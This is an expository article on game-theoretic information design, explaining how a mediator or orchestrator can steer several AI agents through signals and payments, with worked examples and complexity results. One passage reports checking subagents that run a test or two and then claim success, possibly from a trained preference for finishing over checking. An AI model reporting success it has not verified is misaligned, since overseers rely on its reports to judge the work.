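# Steering several AI agents to a joint action: what a mediator can do with information alone, and when it must also pay

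## The mediator, the agents and the two levers

A mediator, in one common game-theoretic sense, is a party that wants several agents to act in a particular way but cannot choose their actions for them. It has two levers: it can control part of what each agent knows when it acts, and it can promise rewards that depend on what the agents do. Economists call using the first lever information design, and *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys the field. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies how little an outsider needs to pay to get agents to behave in a given way when it did not write the rules of their interaction.

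Researchers developed most of this theory to study firms, voters and bidders. It may also apply to groups of AI agents built on large language models, which now negotiate, search and write code together. Such a group often has an orchestrator, a program (frequently a language model itself) that decides which task and which text each agent gets. When the agents have their own aims, the orchestrator is in much the same position as a mediator.

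### Two agents and one project

A *game* consists of a set of agents, the *actions* open to each of them, and a *payoff* for each agent, which is a number that measures how well it does given everyone's actions. Suppose two AI agents manage money for different owners. Each has two actions, to invest in the same project or not, and must choose without seeing the other's choice.

The *state* is a fact that affects payoffs and that only the mediator knows, in this case whether the project is sound. It is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. These probabilities, which everyone accepts before learning anything more, are the *prior*. An agent that invests gets 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad one. In either state it gets 0.5 less if the other agent doesn't invest, perhaps because the project is then short of funds. An agent that doesn't invest gets 0.

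| An agent's payoff | The other agent invests | The other agent stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest, good state | 1 | 0.5 |
| Invest, bad state | −1 | −1.5 |
| Invest, state unknown (expected payoff) | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

The mediator might be the platform that both agents run on. It has seen the project's books and earns a fee on every investment. An *outcome* is a joint probability distribution over states and actions, which describes how often each combination occurs. The *target* is the outcome the mediator wants, which here is that both agents always invest, even in the bad state. Bergemann and Morris base much of their survey on a similar example, with two equally likely states and a small bonus or penalty for firms that invest together.

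Suppose first that the mediator does nothing. If an agent expects the other to invest, its expected payoff from investing is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2. If it expects the other to stay out, its expected payoff from investing is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = −0.7. Staying out gives 0, which is better in both cases, so not investing is a *dominant* action, one that is best whatever the others do. Monderer and Tennenholtz use a slightly looser definition, in which a dominant action is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better. They also point out that predicting that agents will avoid dominated actions requires few assumptions, since almost any definition of rational behaviour rules such actions out.

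A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no agent would gain by changing its own action while the others keep to theirs. An agent therefore has reason to play its part only if it expects the others to play theirs. With no information from the mediator, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to stay out rather than invest, so the worst and best equilibria are the same.

Suppose the mediator reveals the state to both agents. In the good state investing earns 1 or 0.5, so it is dominant. In the bad state it loses 1 or 1.5, so staying out is dominant. Both agents therefore invest only in the good state, which occurs 40% of the time, and each owner can expect 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The theory does not require a target to be good for the agents. Informed agents would refuse this one 60% of the time, and under it each owner would expect −0.2, which is worse than if the project had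 never existed.

### Signals, payments and keeping one's word

The mediator can also reveal only part of what it knows. A *signal* is whatever an agent learns from the mediator before it acts, and a *signalling policy* is a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the probability of each signal to each agent in each state. For example, suppose the mediator sends both agents a favourable report if the state is good. If the state is bad, it tosses a coin and sends both a favourable report on heads or an unfavourable one on tails. Since the good state has probability 0.4, the favourable report goes out with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and an agent that receives it should put the chance of the good state at 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. An unfavourable report means that the state is certainly bad. A signal that simply names an action for its recipient, such as "invest", is a *recommendation*.

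The mediator does not need to see the state, as long as its signals can depend on it. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who does not know what is wrong with a patient but can choose a test, and so how much the result will reveal. An orchestrator does something similar when it forwards a tool's output to one agent and withholds it from another, without reading it.

The mediator does need *commitment*, the ability to fix a rule before the state is settled and to be bound by it afterwards. Without it, a platform using the coin-toss policy would skip the coin once it saw that the project was bad and send the favourable report anyway, since it earns its fee either way. Agents that expected this would learn nothing from any report, so they would fall back on the prior and stay out. Bergemann and Morris therefore have the designer pick its rule first. The state is then realised,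 the signals go out, and the agents act. They admit that real designers often cannot commit in this way, but defend the assumption as a useful benchmark.

Payments depend on commitment too. In Monderer and Tennenholtz's model, the outside party may promise each agent a sum of zero or more for every combination of actions. It cannot fine or charge the agents, or forbid an action. The model assumes that the payer can observe which actions the agents took and that the agents believe it will pay. The *promised payment* is what the mediator commits to pay in each contingency, and the *realised payment* is what it pays in the contingency that occurs. The two can differ greatly. For example, a promise to compensate an agent that invests alone costs nothing if both agents invest.

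### A mediator that plays the agents' moves

Computer scientists also use "mediator" for a more powerful party, one that an agent may authorise to act in its place. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, calls this an action mediator and compares it with a mediator that only makes promises. He illustrates the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Defecting is the dominant strategy, so both defect and get 1.

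The action mediator then publishes an offer. If both agents hand over their move, it will cooperate for both, and if only one does, it will defect for that one. An agent that refuses while the other accepts can get at most 1, compared with 4 for accepting, so both accept without being forced or paid. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this arrangement for language-model agents and compares it to drivers letting a navigation system choose their route. It also tests contracts, in which the agents agree to pay one another depending on what they do. Those transfers sum to zero across the agents, whereas a mediator in Monderer and Tennenholtz's sense pays with money from outside the game.

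An action mediator would not make the investment target achievable, though, because the target is worth −0.2 to each agent, and any agent can guarantee itself 0 by declining to delegate and staying out of the project. Delegation helps when agents would all gain from acting together but cannot trust each other to do it. From here on, "mediator" means the party that sends signals and may pay, and the agents always make their own moves.

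### When a group of AI agents is a game

Many orchestrated systems hardly need any of this. In Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a lead agent creates subagents, gives each part of the task and lets each work in a separate context (the text available to a model when it answers). In a customer support example, a subagent reads an order history of more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and passes on a summary of 50 to 100. This controls information quite strictly, but its purpose is to keep irrelevant text away from the agent that diagnoses the fault. All the agents are working on the same customer's problem for the same operator.

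Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and treat the agents as predictors with no payoffs, so only the orchestrator has a decision problem. It might, for example, hold a belief about whether a piece of code will pass its tests, update that belief with each agent's message, and pay for another query only when the answer is likely to be worth the cost.

Even if we write down payoffs for the agents in such a team, each agent's payoff is the operator's payoff. The joint action that is best for the operator is therefore an equilibrium, because no agent can do better by deviating from it. The agents may still fail to coordinate or lack a fact they need, but the operator has no incentive problem to solve. A rough test for an incentive problem is whether an agent that knew everything the operator knows, and expected the others to follow the plan, would still prefer to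 do something else. In the investment example, it would whenever the state is bad.

The clearest reason for a "yes" is that the agents have different principals, the people or organisations they act for. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) assumes that an agent has to put its principal's interests first, so cooperation makes sense only where both sides gain. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects dealings between the agents of different people and firms to become routine.

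Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a small working example. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how they would like their agent to bargain. Each person's answers went into the instructions for their Claude agent. A Slack channel then cycled through the agents at random, and each could list an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. Nobody intervened once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

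In the vocabulary above, the actions were posts, offers and acceptances, and the payoffs belonged to the owners. Each owner had a $100 budget that grew with sales and shrank with purchases, so a dollar more for the seller of an item was a dollar less for the buyer. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 in one run of the market and $38 in another, where a weaker model represented the seller. The state was what each owner would settle for, though every agent already knew its own owner's part of it. Anthropic collected the interviews and wrote the instructions, so it could have acted as a mediator by deciding how much of one owner's answers another owner's agent would see, but it did not steer the agents towards any particular set of trades.

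Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) study that unused choice in *Who Should Know What?*. Suppose a buyer hopes to pay $500 but would pay up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs the $1,000 figure to know when to walk away, but a seller's agent that saw it would know how high to push the price. A market operator could reveal the figure, reveal only that some price would suit both sides, or reveal nothing. Each of these is a signalling policy. In their experiments, revealing more detail raised the total gains from trade for some models and lowered them for others.

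Agents with different owners can be copies of the same model. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) ran groups of ten copies of one model with identical instructions. Each copy had its own payoff, which in several of the games was enough to put private gain in conflict with the good of the group. The operator chose only which agents saw whose past moves and could not change payoffs or messages.

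An agent's payoff may also differ from its owner's by accident. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later market in which employees exchanged books, each agent ranked the books based on a five-minute chat. Its ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. A mediator that predicts such an agent's behavior from its owner's interests will sometimes be wrong.

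A harder case is an agent that serves a single operator but has picked up a goal of its own in training. Anthropic describes subagents whose only job is to check other agents' work, but which run one or two tests, see them pass and report success. They may be careless, or they may have learned to prefer finishing over checking, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. The difference matters because a change in payoffs gives a careless agent no particular reason to improve.

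What could count as a payment depends on the agent. For an agent that trades on someone's behalf, it can be money credited to the owner. For a model still in training, the operator can add to the numerical reward that training maximises. It is much less clear what an orchestrator could offer a trained model that has instructions to complete a task but no budget, owner or future that a payment could benefit.

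### What the answer turns on

If the agents do have payoffs of their own and the mediator knows them, whether information is enough depends first on whether the target is an equilibrium. If it is, no agent gains by deviating alone, and the mediator only has to get all of them to expect it. In the investment example, the target is not an equilibrium under the prior, because an agent that expects the other to invest gains 0.2 by staying out. The mediator therefore has to change what the agents believe, settle for a more modest target, or pay.

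When there are several equilibria, the outcome depends on which one the agents play. Under the coin-toss policy, a favourable report leaves both agents with a 0.57 chance of the good state. Investing is then worth about 0.14 if the other agent invests and about −0.36 if it does not, so both investing and both staying out are equilibria. Under *favourable selection*, where agents play the equilibrium the mediator likes best, they invest after every favourable report, which is 70% of the time, compared with 40% when the mediator opens the books. Under *adverse selection*, where they play the one it likes least, they never invest, and the mediator would have done better to open the books. Bergemann and Morris assume favourable selection through most of their survey. They note that with a single agent the assumption only breaks ties.

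Finally, it matters whether play is repeated. Two agents that meet a new project every week can learn from the payoffs of their earlier choices instead of reasoning their way to an equilibrium. They can also check whether the mediator's favourable reports were right as often as its policy implies and whether promised money arrived. Averaged over enough weeks, payments that the mediator makes only while the agents are learning become negligible, unlike those it must make every week.

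## What information alone can reach if agents follow recommendations

With favourable selection, the coin-toss policy gets both agents to invest 70% of the time. A better policy raises this to 80%, the most that information alone can achieve. The reasoning is easiest to follow with a single agent, which does not have to guess what others will do.

### Persuading one agent

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The judge wants to reach the correct verdict, so she convicts only if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Before any investigation, the chance of guilt is 0.3. If she learns nothing more, she always acquits, and if she learns the truth, she convicts 30% of the time.

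The prosecutor can choose the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must report whatever it finds. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. An incriminating result then occurs with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. In half of those cases the defendant is guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. So she convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She isn't making a mistake, because her verdicts are right 70% of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone.

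An agent's belief after it sees a signal is its *posterior*. Here the judge's posterior chance of guilt is 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Weighted by those probabilities, the posteriors average 0.3, which is the prior. The average must equal the prior because a rational agent cannot expect evidence to push its belief in a particular direction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so every spread of posteriors that averages to the prior has a signal that produces it.

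This lets us find the best policy from a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief. The payoff is 0 for any belief below 0.5 and 1 from there on. A signal that leads to one of two posteriors gives the prosecutor an expected payoff on the straight line between two points of the graph. The best he can do is therefore the height, at the prior, of the lowest concave curve that is nowhere below the graph. Finding that curve is called *concavification*. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, so its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6. In general, the prosecutor does best by revealing nothing if the graph is concave and everything if it is convex.

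The method does not extend easily to several agents. What one agent should do depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they believe, including about the first agent's beliefs, and so on. Smolin and Yamashita (2025), in *Information Design in Smooth Games*, recommend working directly with actions instead. They also note that the single-agent method still applies if every agent must get the same signal, because all of them then end up with the same belief.

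### Coordinating several agents when nothing is hidden

The idea of recommending actions is older than the theory of persuasion. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the *correlated equilibrium* for games with no unknown state. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a distribution that everyone knows and tells each agent only its own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent expects to gain by taking a different action, whichever one it is told. Although the mediator has no facts to reveal, an agent can still learn something from its recommendation about what the others are likely to do.

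The game of Chicken shows what this can achieve. Two agents each choose to yield or dare. The first number in each cell below is the payoff of the agent choosing the row.

| | Other yields | Other dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Dare | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The total is highest when both agents yield, but each would rather dare if the other yields. Suppose the mediator has probability p of telling both agents to yield, q of telling the first to dare and the second to yield, q of the reverse, and r of telling both to dare. An agent told to yield will obey if 6p + 2q is at least 7p, so p can be at most 2q. An agent told to dare will obey if 7q is at least 6q + 2r, so r can be at most q/2.

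If both dare, the payoffs are zero, so the best policy sets r = 0. It then makes p as large as obedience allows, since both yielding gives a total of 12 and one daring gives only 9. That means p = 1/2 and q = 1/4, and each agent can expect 6/2 + 2/4 + 7/4 = 5.25. (Treating the agents alike costs nothing, because averaging a lopsided policy with its mirror image leaves the total unchanged.)

The recommendations have to be private. An agent told to yield infers a 2/3 chance that the other was also told to yield and a 1/3 chance that it was told to dare. Yielding and daring then have the same expected payoff, 14/3 or about 4.67, so the agent has no reason to disobey. If it could see that the other had also been told to yield, it would dare. With public signals, the agents can only play one of the game's ordinary Nash equilibria after each signal, and the best of these for the pair gives each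 agent about 4.67.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator like this can't get either agent to cooperate. Take the same payoffs as before (4 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). An agent gains 2 by defecting if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects, so no belief about the other agent makes cooperation worthwhile. To see what this means for recommendations, let p be the probability that the mediator tells both agents to cooperate, and q the probability that it tells the first agent to cooperate and the second to defect. When the first agent is told to cooperate, obeying adds 4p to its expected payoff and defecting adds 6p + q. Obeying is at least as good only if p and q are both zero, in which case the mediator never recommends cooperating to that agent. The same holds for the second agent.

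In the investment example, by contrast, staying out is dominant only on average across the two states. Information can stop an action from being dominant if it is dominant only on average, but not if it is dominant in every state.

### The obedience inequalities

Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, combine the two settings, so that the mediator both knows something the agents don't and coordinates what they do. Write ψ(θ) for the prior probability of state θ, and σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) for the probability that the mediator, in that state, recommends action aᵢ to agent i and the actions a₋ᵢ to the others. Agent i's payoff is uᵢ. The policy satisfies *obedience* if, for every agent i, every action aᵢ that the mediator might recommend to it and every alternative bᵢ,

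∑ ψ(θ) · σ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | θ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all states θ and all combinations a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions. The square bracket is what the agent gains by obeying in one particular case, and the two factors in front are the probability of that case. The agent knows its own recommendation but not the state or what the others heard, so it adds up the gains over everything it can't see. Strictly, it should divide by the probability of hearing aᵢ to get its posterior, but that number is the same on both sides of the comparison and drops out.

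A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* (BCE) is an outcome that satisfies all these inequalities. With one state, a BCE is a correlated equilibrium in Aumann's sense, and with one agent, it is an outcome of the kind Kamenica and Gentzkow study. The main result is that a mediator can reach an outcome with information alone if and only if the outcome is a BCE.

One direction is immediate. If an outcome satisfies obedience, the mediator can draw recommendations from it, and following them is an equilibrium.

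Conversely, plain recommendations can achieve anything that more elaborate signals can. In any equilibrium of any signalling policy, the mediator can replace each signal with the name of the action the agent takes after seeing it. An agent that used to invest after either of two reports now hears "invest" in both cases, so it knows less than before. But investing was its best action after each report, so it is still the best when the agent can't tell which one it would have received. Every agent therefore obeys, and the outcome is the same. Economists call this kind of argument a *revelation principle*.

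A mediator never gains by telling agents more than they need to choose an action, because extra detail creates more situations in which an agent might prefer to disobey. Each situation adds an inequality that the recommendations must satisfy.

Information the agents already have limits the mediator in the same way. Bergemann and Morris show this with a single firm that gains 0.55 from investing in a good state and loses 1 in a bad one, with both states equally likely. If the firm has its own source that is right with probability 0.6, the mediator loses nothing, because evidence that weak would not persuade the firm to invest, even if it pointed to the good state. A more accurate source shrinks the set of reachable outcomes, and the mediator has no influence once the source is always right.

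The mediator does worse if it cannot see what the agents know. It can ask them, but then reporting honestly must also be in their interest. If it cannot ask, it has to send each agent a list of recommendations, one for each thing the agent might know, and the agent can read the whole list.

The result also assumes that agents play the equilibrium the mediator wants, since an outcome counts as reached if it is one equilibrium of the game, even if there are others. Bergemann and Morris also assume that the mediator can use any signalling policy, that agents can use information without spending resources on it, that nobody else sends signals, and that agents act only once.

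### Why the investment example stops at 0.8

Suppose the mediator recommends investing to both agents whenever the project is good, and with probability p when it is bad. The agents always hear the same thing, so an agent that obeys never invests alone. The obedience inequality for "invest" is

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × p × (−1) ≥ 0,

which holds as long as p is at most 2/3. At p = 2/3 both agents invest with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, twice as often as when the mediator reveals the state. An agent that hears "stay out" knows that the project is bad and would lose 1.5 by investing alone, so it obeys as well.

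No policy does better. For any policy and either agent, let G be the probability that the project is good and the agent invests, B the probability that the project is bad and the agent invests, and A the probability that the agent invests alone, in either state. Investing alone lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5, so its expected payoff from following the policy is G − B − 0.5A. The agent will follow the policy only if this is at least 0, so B can be at most G − 0.5A. The project is good only 40% of the time, so G is at most 0.4, and so is B. The agent therefore invests with probability at most 0.8, so the probability that both agents invest is also at most 0.8.

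Under this policy, each owner's expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the same as if the project did not exist. It would be 0.4 if the mediator revealed everything. As with the judge, the mediator uses the whole value of its information to get the actions it wants.

It has also left the agents exactly indifferent, so an agent that thought the prior chance of a good project was 0.39 rather than 0.4 would refuse. A cautious mediator might lower p to 0.6. Both agents would then invest 76% of the time, and each would expect to gain 0.04.

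### When the agents should hear different things

In the investment example, the mediator can announce its recommendation publicly. Each agent does better if the other invests too, so recommending investment to both makes each more willing to follow. When one agent's investment instead lowers the other's return, Bergemann and Morris find that the mediator does better with private recommendations that sometimes go to only one agent. Suppose two firms face equally likely states, and investing earns 0.55 in the good state and −1 in the bad one, less 0.05 if both invest. To maximize investment, the mediator should privately recommend it to both firms in the good state and to exactly one, picked at random, in the bad state. Each firm then invests in half of the bad cases, compared with at most about 48% if the recommendations were public.

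The gap between private and public signals is much larger when the mediator cares about the combination of actions. In *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, Dughmi and Xu (2016) describe a mediator that needs only one of n agents to say yes. Each agent gains 1 by saying yes in the good state and loses 1 by saying yes in the bad state, whatever the others do. The good state has probability 1/(n + 1), which is 0.1 with nine agents. The mediator privately recommends "yes" to all nine agents in the good state and to one chosen at random in the bad state. The probability that the state is good and a given agent hears "yes" is 0.1, and the probability that the state is bad and it hears "yes" is 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. An agent that hears "yes" therefore considers the two states equally likely and obeys, so the mediator always gets at least one yes. With a public signal, all nine agents make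 the same choice, and they say yes with probability at most 0.2.

In this example, the mediator can get most of the benefit without coordinating the messages. It could recommend "yes" to every agent in the good state and, in the bad state, to each agent independently with probability 1/9. At least one agent would then accept about 69% of the time. Dughmi and Xu prove more generally that if there are two states and each further acceptance is worth no more to the mediator than the one before, independent draws achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best private policy achieves. The mediator can use them without knowing its own objective exactly.

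Private messages may also leak. A manager often sees what their staff have received, and a lead agent may read its subagents' inputs. *Designing Information in a Forest* (Zabarnyi, 2026) works out an example with two equally likely states and three agents, where the mediator needs at least two agents to accept. The first accepts if it thinks the good state has probability at least 1/2, and the other two need at least 2/3. If all messages are private, the mediator always succeeds. It tells the first agent nothing about the state, so that agent always accepts, and in the bad state it gets exactly one of the other two to accept.

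If the first agent can read the messages to the other two, this policy succeeds only half the time, because the two messages together reveal the state and the first agent refuses in every bad state. The highest success probability any policy can reach is then 5/6, or 3/4 if the second agent can also read the third's messages.

The assumption that signals can depend on the whole state may fail too. *Persuasion by Parts* (Jia, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a mediator that must rely on several sources, each of which sees only one part of the state. In the simplest case there are two components, each equally likely to be worth 1 or −2, and an agent accepts if it expects the total to be at least 0. A mediator with access to both components can send one favourable signal whenever at least one of them is good. The expected total given that signal is 0, so the agent accepts with probability 3/4. If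 each source has to signal without knowing what the other has seen, the highest achievable probability is 3/5. When the components are independent, the loss is bounded even with many sources. When they are correlated, a mediator that could get acceptance half the time with full access may almost never get it with separate sources.

### Checking a target

To test whether information alone can reach a particular target, a mediator first checks that the target gives each state its prior probability, since signals cannot change how often projects are good. It then computes the obedience sum for each agent, each action the target sometimes assigns to that agent, and each alternative action. The target is reachable if it passes the first check and every sum is at least zero. With n agents and m actions each, this takes at most n × m × (m − 1) sums, or four in the investment example.

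Adding up each agent's inequalities gives a simpler test that rules out many targets. Following the plan must be worth at least as much to the agent as taking any one action every time while the others still follow the plan. "Both always invest" fails because each agent would do better by always staying out. "Both always yield" fails in Chicken because an agent that always dared would get 7 instead of 6. When each agent has only two actions, every target that passes the test can be reached. With three or more, a target can pass and still be out of reach, because an agent might gain by disobeying one recommendation even though it would lose by ignoring all of them.

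A failed inequality also shows which agent would disobey, after which recommendation, and how much the agent would gain by disobeying. A payment would have to cover that gain.

### How hard it is to find the best policy

Finding the best target is harder than checking one, but the mediator can do it by solving a *linear program*, which means maximising one weighted sum subject to limits on others. The sums here are the mediator's expected payoff and the left side of each obedience inequality, all of which are weighted sums of the probabilities σ. Computers can solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

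The program can be very large because it needs a separate probability for each combination of actions in each state. With two states and two actions per agent, that makes 8 probabilities for two agents, 2,048 for ten and over two billion for thirty. The number of obedience inequalities grows much more slowly, reaching only 60 for thirty agents. An ordinary solver is enough for a handful of agents.

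If each agent's payoff can depend in any way on what all the others do, just writing the game down takes a table about as large as the program. A faster method is possible only when the payoffs have a shorter description. Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko proposed the simplification that most later work uses, in which each agent has two actions and cares only about its own action and the state, while the mediator cares about the combination of all the agents' actions.

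For this case, Dughmi and Xu found a way to solve the program without listing all the combinations. Every linear program has a *dual*, in which the variables and constraints swap roles. Here the dual has few variables but a constraint for every group of agents that might accept. An algorithm can still solve it if it can quickly find a constraint that a proposed solution breaks. Finding one reduces to a simpler task. Given a positive or negative weight for each agent, the algorithm must find the group with the highest total of its value to the mediator and its members' weights. Dughmi and Xu prove that the best private policy can be computed in polynomial time exactly when this task can.

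The difficulty of the task depends on the mediator's objective. If only the number of acceptances matters, the mediator can simply pick the agents with the highest weights for each possible group size and then compare the sizes. The task is also tractable if each further acceptance is worth at least as much as the one before (a *supermodular* objective). If each is worth no more than the one before (*submodular*), the task is *NP-hard*, which means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The mediator can still get close to 63% of the best value in polynomial time, but guaranteeing a larger share is NP-hard even with two states. *Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (2016) had already proved the two-state versions of the results for submodular objectives and for objectives that depend only on the number of acceptances.

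Good public signals are harder to compute than good private ones, even though the mediator has only one message to choose. A private recommendation has to satisfy an agent only on average over all the occasions when the agent hears it, whereas a public signal has to suit every agent it is meant to persuade at the same time. To prove the hardness result, Dughmi and Xu use a network in which each point stands for both an agent and a possible state. They set the payoffs so that two linked agents never both accept after the same signal. A good public policy then has to sort most of the network into a few large groups with no links inside them, which is a version of the graph-colouring problem and known to be hard. Even getting within a constant factor of the best public policy is therefore NP-hard, including when the mediator simply wants as many acceptances as possible.

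The proof needs as many states as agents. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reports that Xu later found a polynomial-time method for a fixed number of states, provided the payoffs avoid certain coincidences. It also describes a hardness result by Aviad Rubinstein for two agents playing a zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss. With private signals, a two-agent game gives a small linear program, so the difficulty in Rubinstein's case comes from the signals being public rather than from the number of agents.

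Finding the mediator's best policy can be harder when messages are partly shared than when they are fully private or fully public. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) considers agents that each listen to some of the mediator's channels, and identifies objectives for which the problem is NP-hard in general but tractable in the fully private and fully public cases. Zabarnyi finds a similar pattern when some agents see others' messages. Supermodular objectives, which are tractable with private signals, become NP-hard to optimize even if the agents are split into separate chains of three, where each agent also sees the messages of those below it. Objectives that depend only on how many agents accept stay tractable as long as, whenever two agents both see a third agent's messages, one of the two also sees the other's.

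All of these methods assume that the mediator knows what each agent wants. *Multi-Receiver Online Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) drops this assumption and gives the mediator only a probability distribution over each agent's payoffs. Finding a policy that achieves any fixed fraction of the best value is then NP-hard, even when the objective is supermodular or depends only on how many agents act. Not knowing the prior over states is much less of an obstacle. Dughmi and Xu show that a mediator that can only sample states can still compute a nearly optimal private policy, and that agents could gain only slightly by disobeying it.

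The assumption that agents don't affect each other also excludes the investment example. *Persuading Stable Matching* (2025) points out that models in which agents do affect each other include the simpler models as special cases. The hardness results therefore carry over to these more general models, but the fast methods do not.

Agents may also act several times and learn things along the way. *Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (2019) studies agents that decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear any recommendation. It gives a polynomial-time method for two agents and proves that the problem is NP-hard for three. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2022) traces much of the difficulty in sequential games to the mediator's memory. The usual versions of correlated equilibrium for these games treat the mediator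 as if it forgets what the agents told it, and finding the best such equilibrium is NP-hard. If the mediator can receive messages, remember them and pass information on, the best equilibrium can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the game, even if the agents can lie. If they can stay silent but not lie, the linear program for finding it is almost as small as the game itself.

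## What information alone can guarantee when agents may settle on a worse equilibrium

Like the coin-toss policy, the policy that can get both agents to invest 80% of the time has a second equilibrium in which neither ever invests. An agent that hears "invest" under this policy puts the chance of a good project at 0.5, so it breaks even if the other agent also invests but loses 0.5 on average if it invests alone. The more cautious policy, meant to get both to invest 76% of the time, has the same problem, because an agent that hears "invest" puts the chance of a good project at only about 0.53 and still loses about 0.45 on average if it invests alone.

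A Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) is therefore only one possible result of a signalling policy. Oyama (2023), in *Smallest Equilibrium Implementation in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, gives a similar example with two identical investors. Never investing is again an equilibrium under the best BCE's recommendations, and no other policy can guarantee the best BCE's outcome or anything close to it.

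The argument for plain recommendations also fails. Merging two signals that lead to the same action preserves the equilibrium the mediator wants, but it can create new ones, because an agent with a strong reason to invest can no longer tell that it has one.

### Planning for the worst equilibrium

A mediator implements an outcome under adverse selection if some signalling policy produces it even when the agents play the equilibrium the mediator likes least. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2020), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, identify which outcomes can be implemented this way when each agent either acts or doesn't, and the gain from acting rises or stays the same as more of the others act. The investment example is one such game.

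These games always have a *smallest equilibrium*, and any agent that acts in it also acts in every other equilibrium. One way to find it is to start with nobody acting and let each agent switch if it would strictly gain. Every switch makes acting more attractive to the other agents, so nobody switches back, and the process ends at the smallest equilibrium. This is the worst equilibrium for a mediator that wants more action. It is also a plausible prediction if agents stay out by default and act only when they have a compelling reason.

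The risk that agents settle on a worse equilibrium matters less when their actions hurt one another. *Information Design and Full Implementation in Nonatomic Games* (2025) covers markets in which each firm is tiny and earns less profit when the others produce more. It proves that, for any Bayes correlated equilibrium (BCE) the mediator targets, the mediator can choose signals so that every equilibrium gives the firms almost exactly the same total payoff as that BCE. The result does not extend to games where agents benefit from each other's actions.

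### What a public report can guarantee

Suppose the mediator sends both agents the same report. A favourable report rules out the equilibrium in which both stay out only if it makes investing worthwhile even for an agent that expects the other to stay out. If the report raises the chance of a good project to q, investing alone is worth 0.5q − 1.5(1 − q) = 2q − 1.5, which is positive only if q exceeds 0.75. The project is good with probability 0.4, so the mediator can send such a report with probability at most 0.4/0.75, or about 0.533.

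The mediator gets just under 0.533 by sending the favourable report whenever the project is good and slightly less than two-ninths of the time when it is bad. At exactly two-ninths, the report would leave agents believing the project is good with probability 0.75, and a pessimistic agent would be indifferent and might stay out.

This policy is wasteful because it makes both agents willing to invest alone, when only one needs to be. If agent B knows that agent A will invest whatever happens, B will invest at any belief above 0.5.

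### Lining the agents up

Private signals let the mediator use this slack. The condition they have to meet is *sequential obedience*, and it works as follows.

1. In each state, the mediator picks which agents it will tell to act and puts them in a line, possibly at random.
2. An agent in the line knows how the mediator draws lines, but not its own place or the state.
3. The agent supposes that everyone ahead of it will act and that nobody behind it will.
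4. Averaged over all the states and lines it might be in, acting must be strictly better than not acting.

With ψ(θ) again standing for the prior, write ρ(γ | θ) for the probability of line γ in state θ. Let dᵢ(S, θ) be what agent i gains by acting when the agents in the set S act and the others don't. Sequential obedience requires, for every agent i that is ever in a line,

∑ ψ(θ) · ρ(γ | θ) · dᵢ(agents ahead of i in γ, θ) > 0,

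where the sum runs over all states and all lines that include i. The ordinary obedience condition for acting has the same form, except that it counts everyone in the line as acting and allows the sum to be zero.

The line is imaginary. The agents all act at once, and the order only describes how much company a pessimistic agent can count on.

In the investment example, let a coin toss decide who is first. An agent in a line then expects company half the time. Investing is worth 1 or 0.5 in the good state, which averages 0.75, and −1 or −1.5 in the bad state, which averages −1.25. If b is the probability that the project is bad and the mediator recommends investing anyway, sequential obedience requires

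0.4 × 0.75 − 1.25b > 0,

so b must be less than 0.24. Both agents therefore invest with probability just under 0.4 + 0.24 = 0.64.

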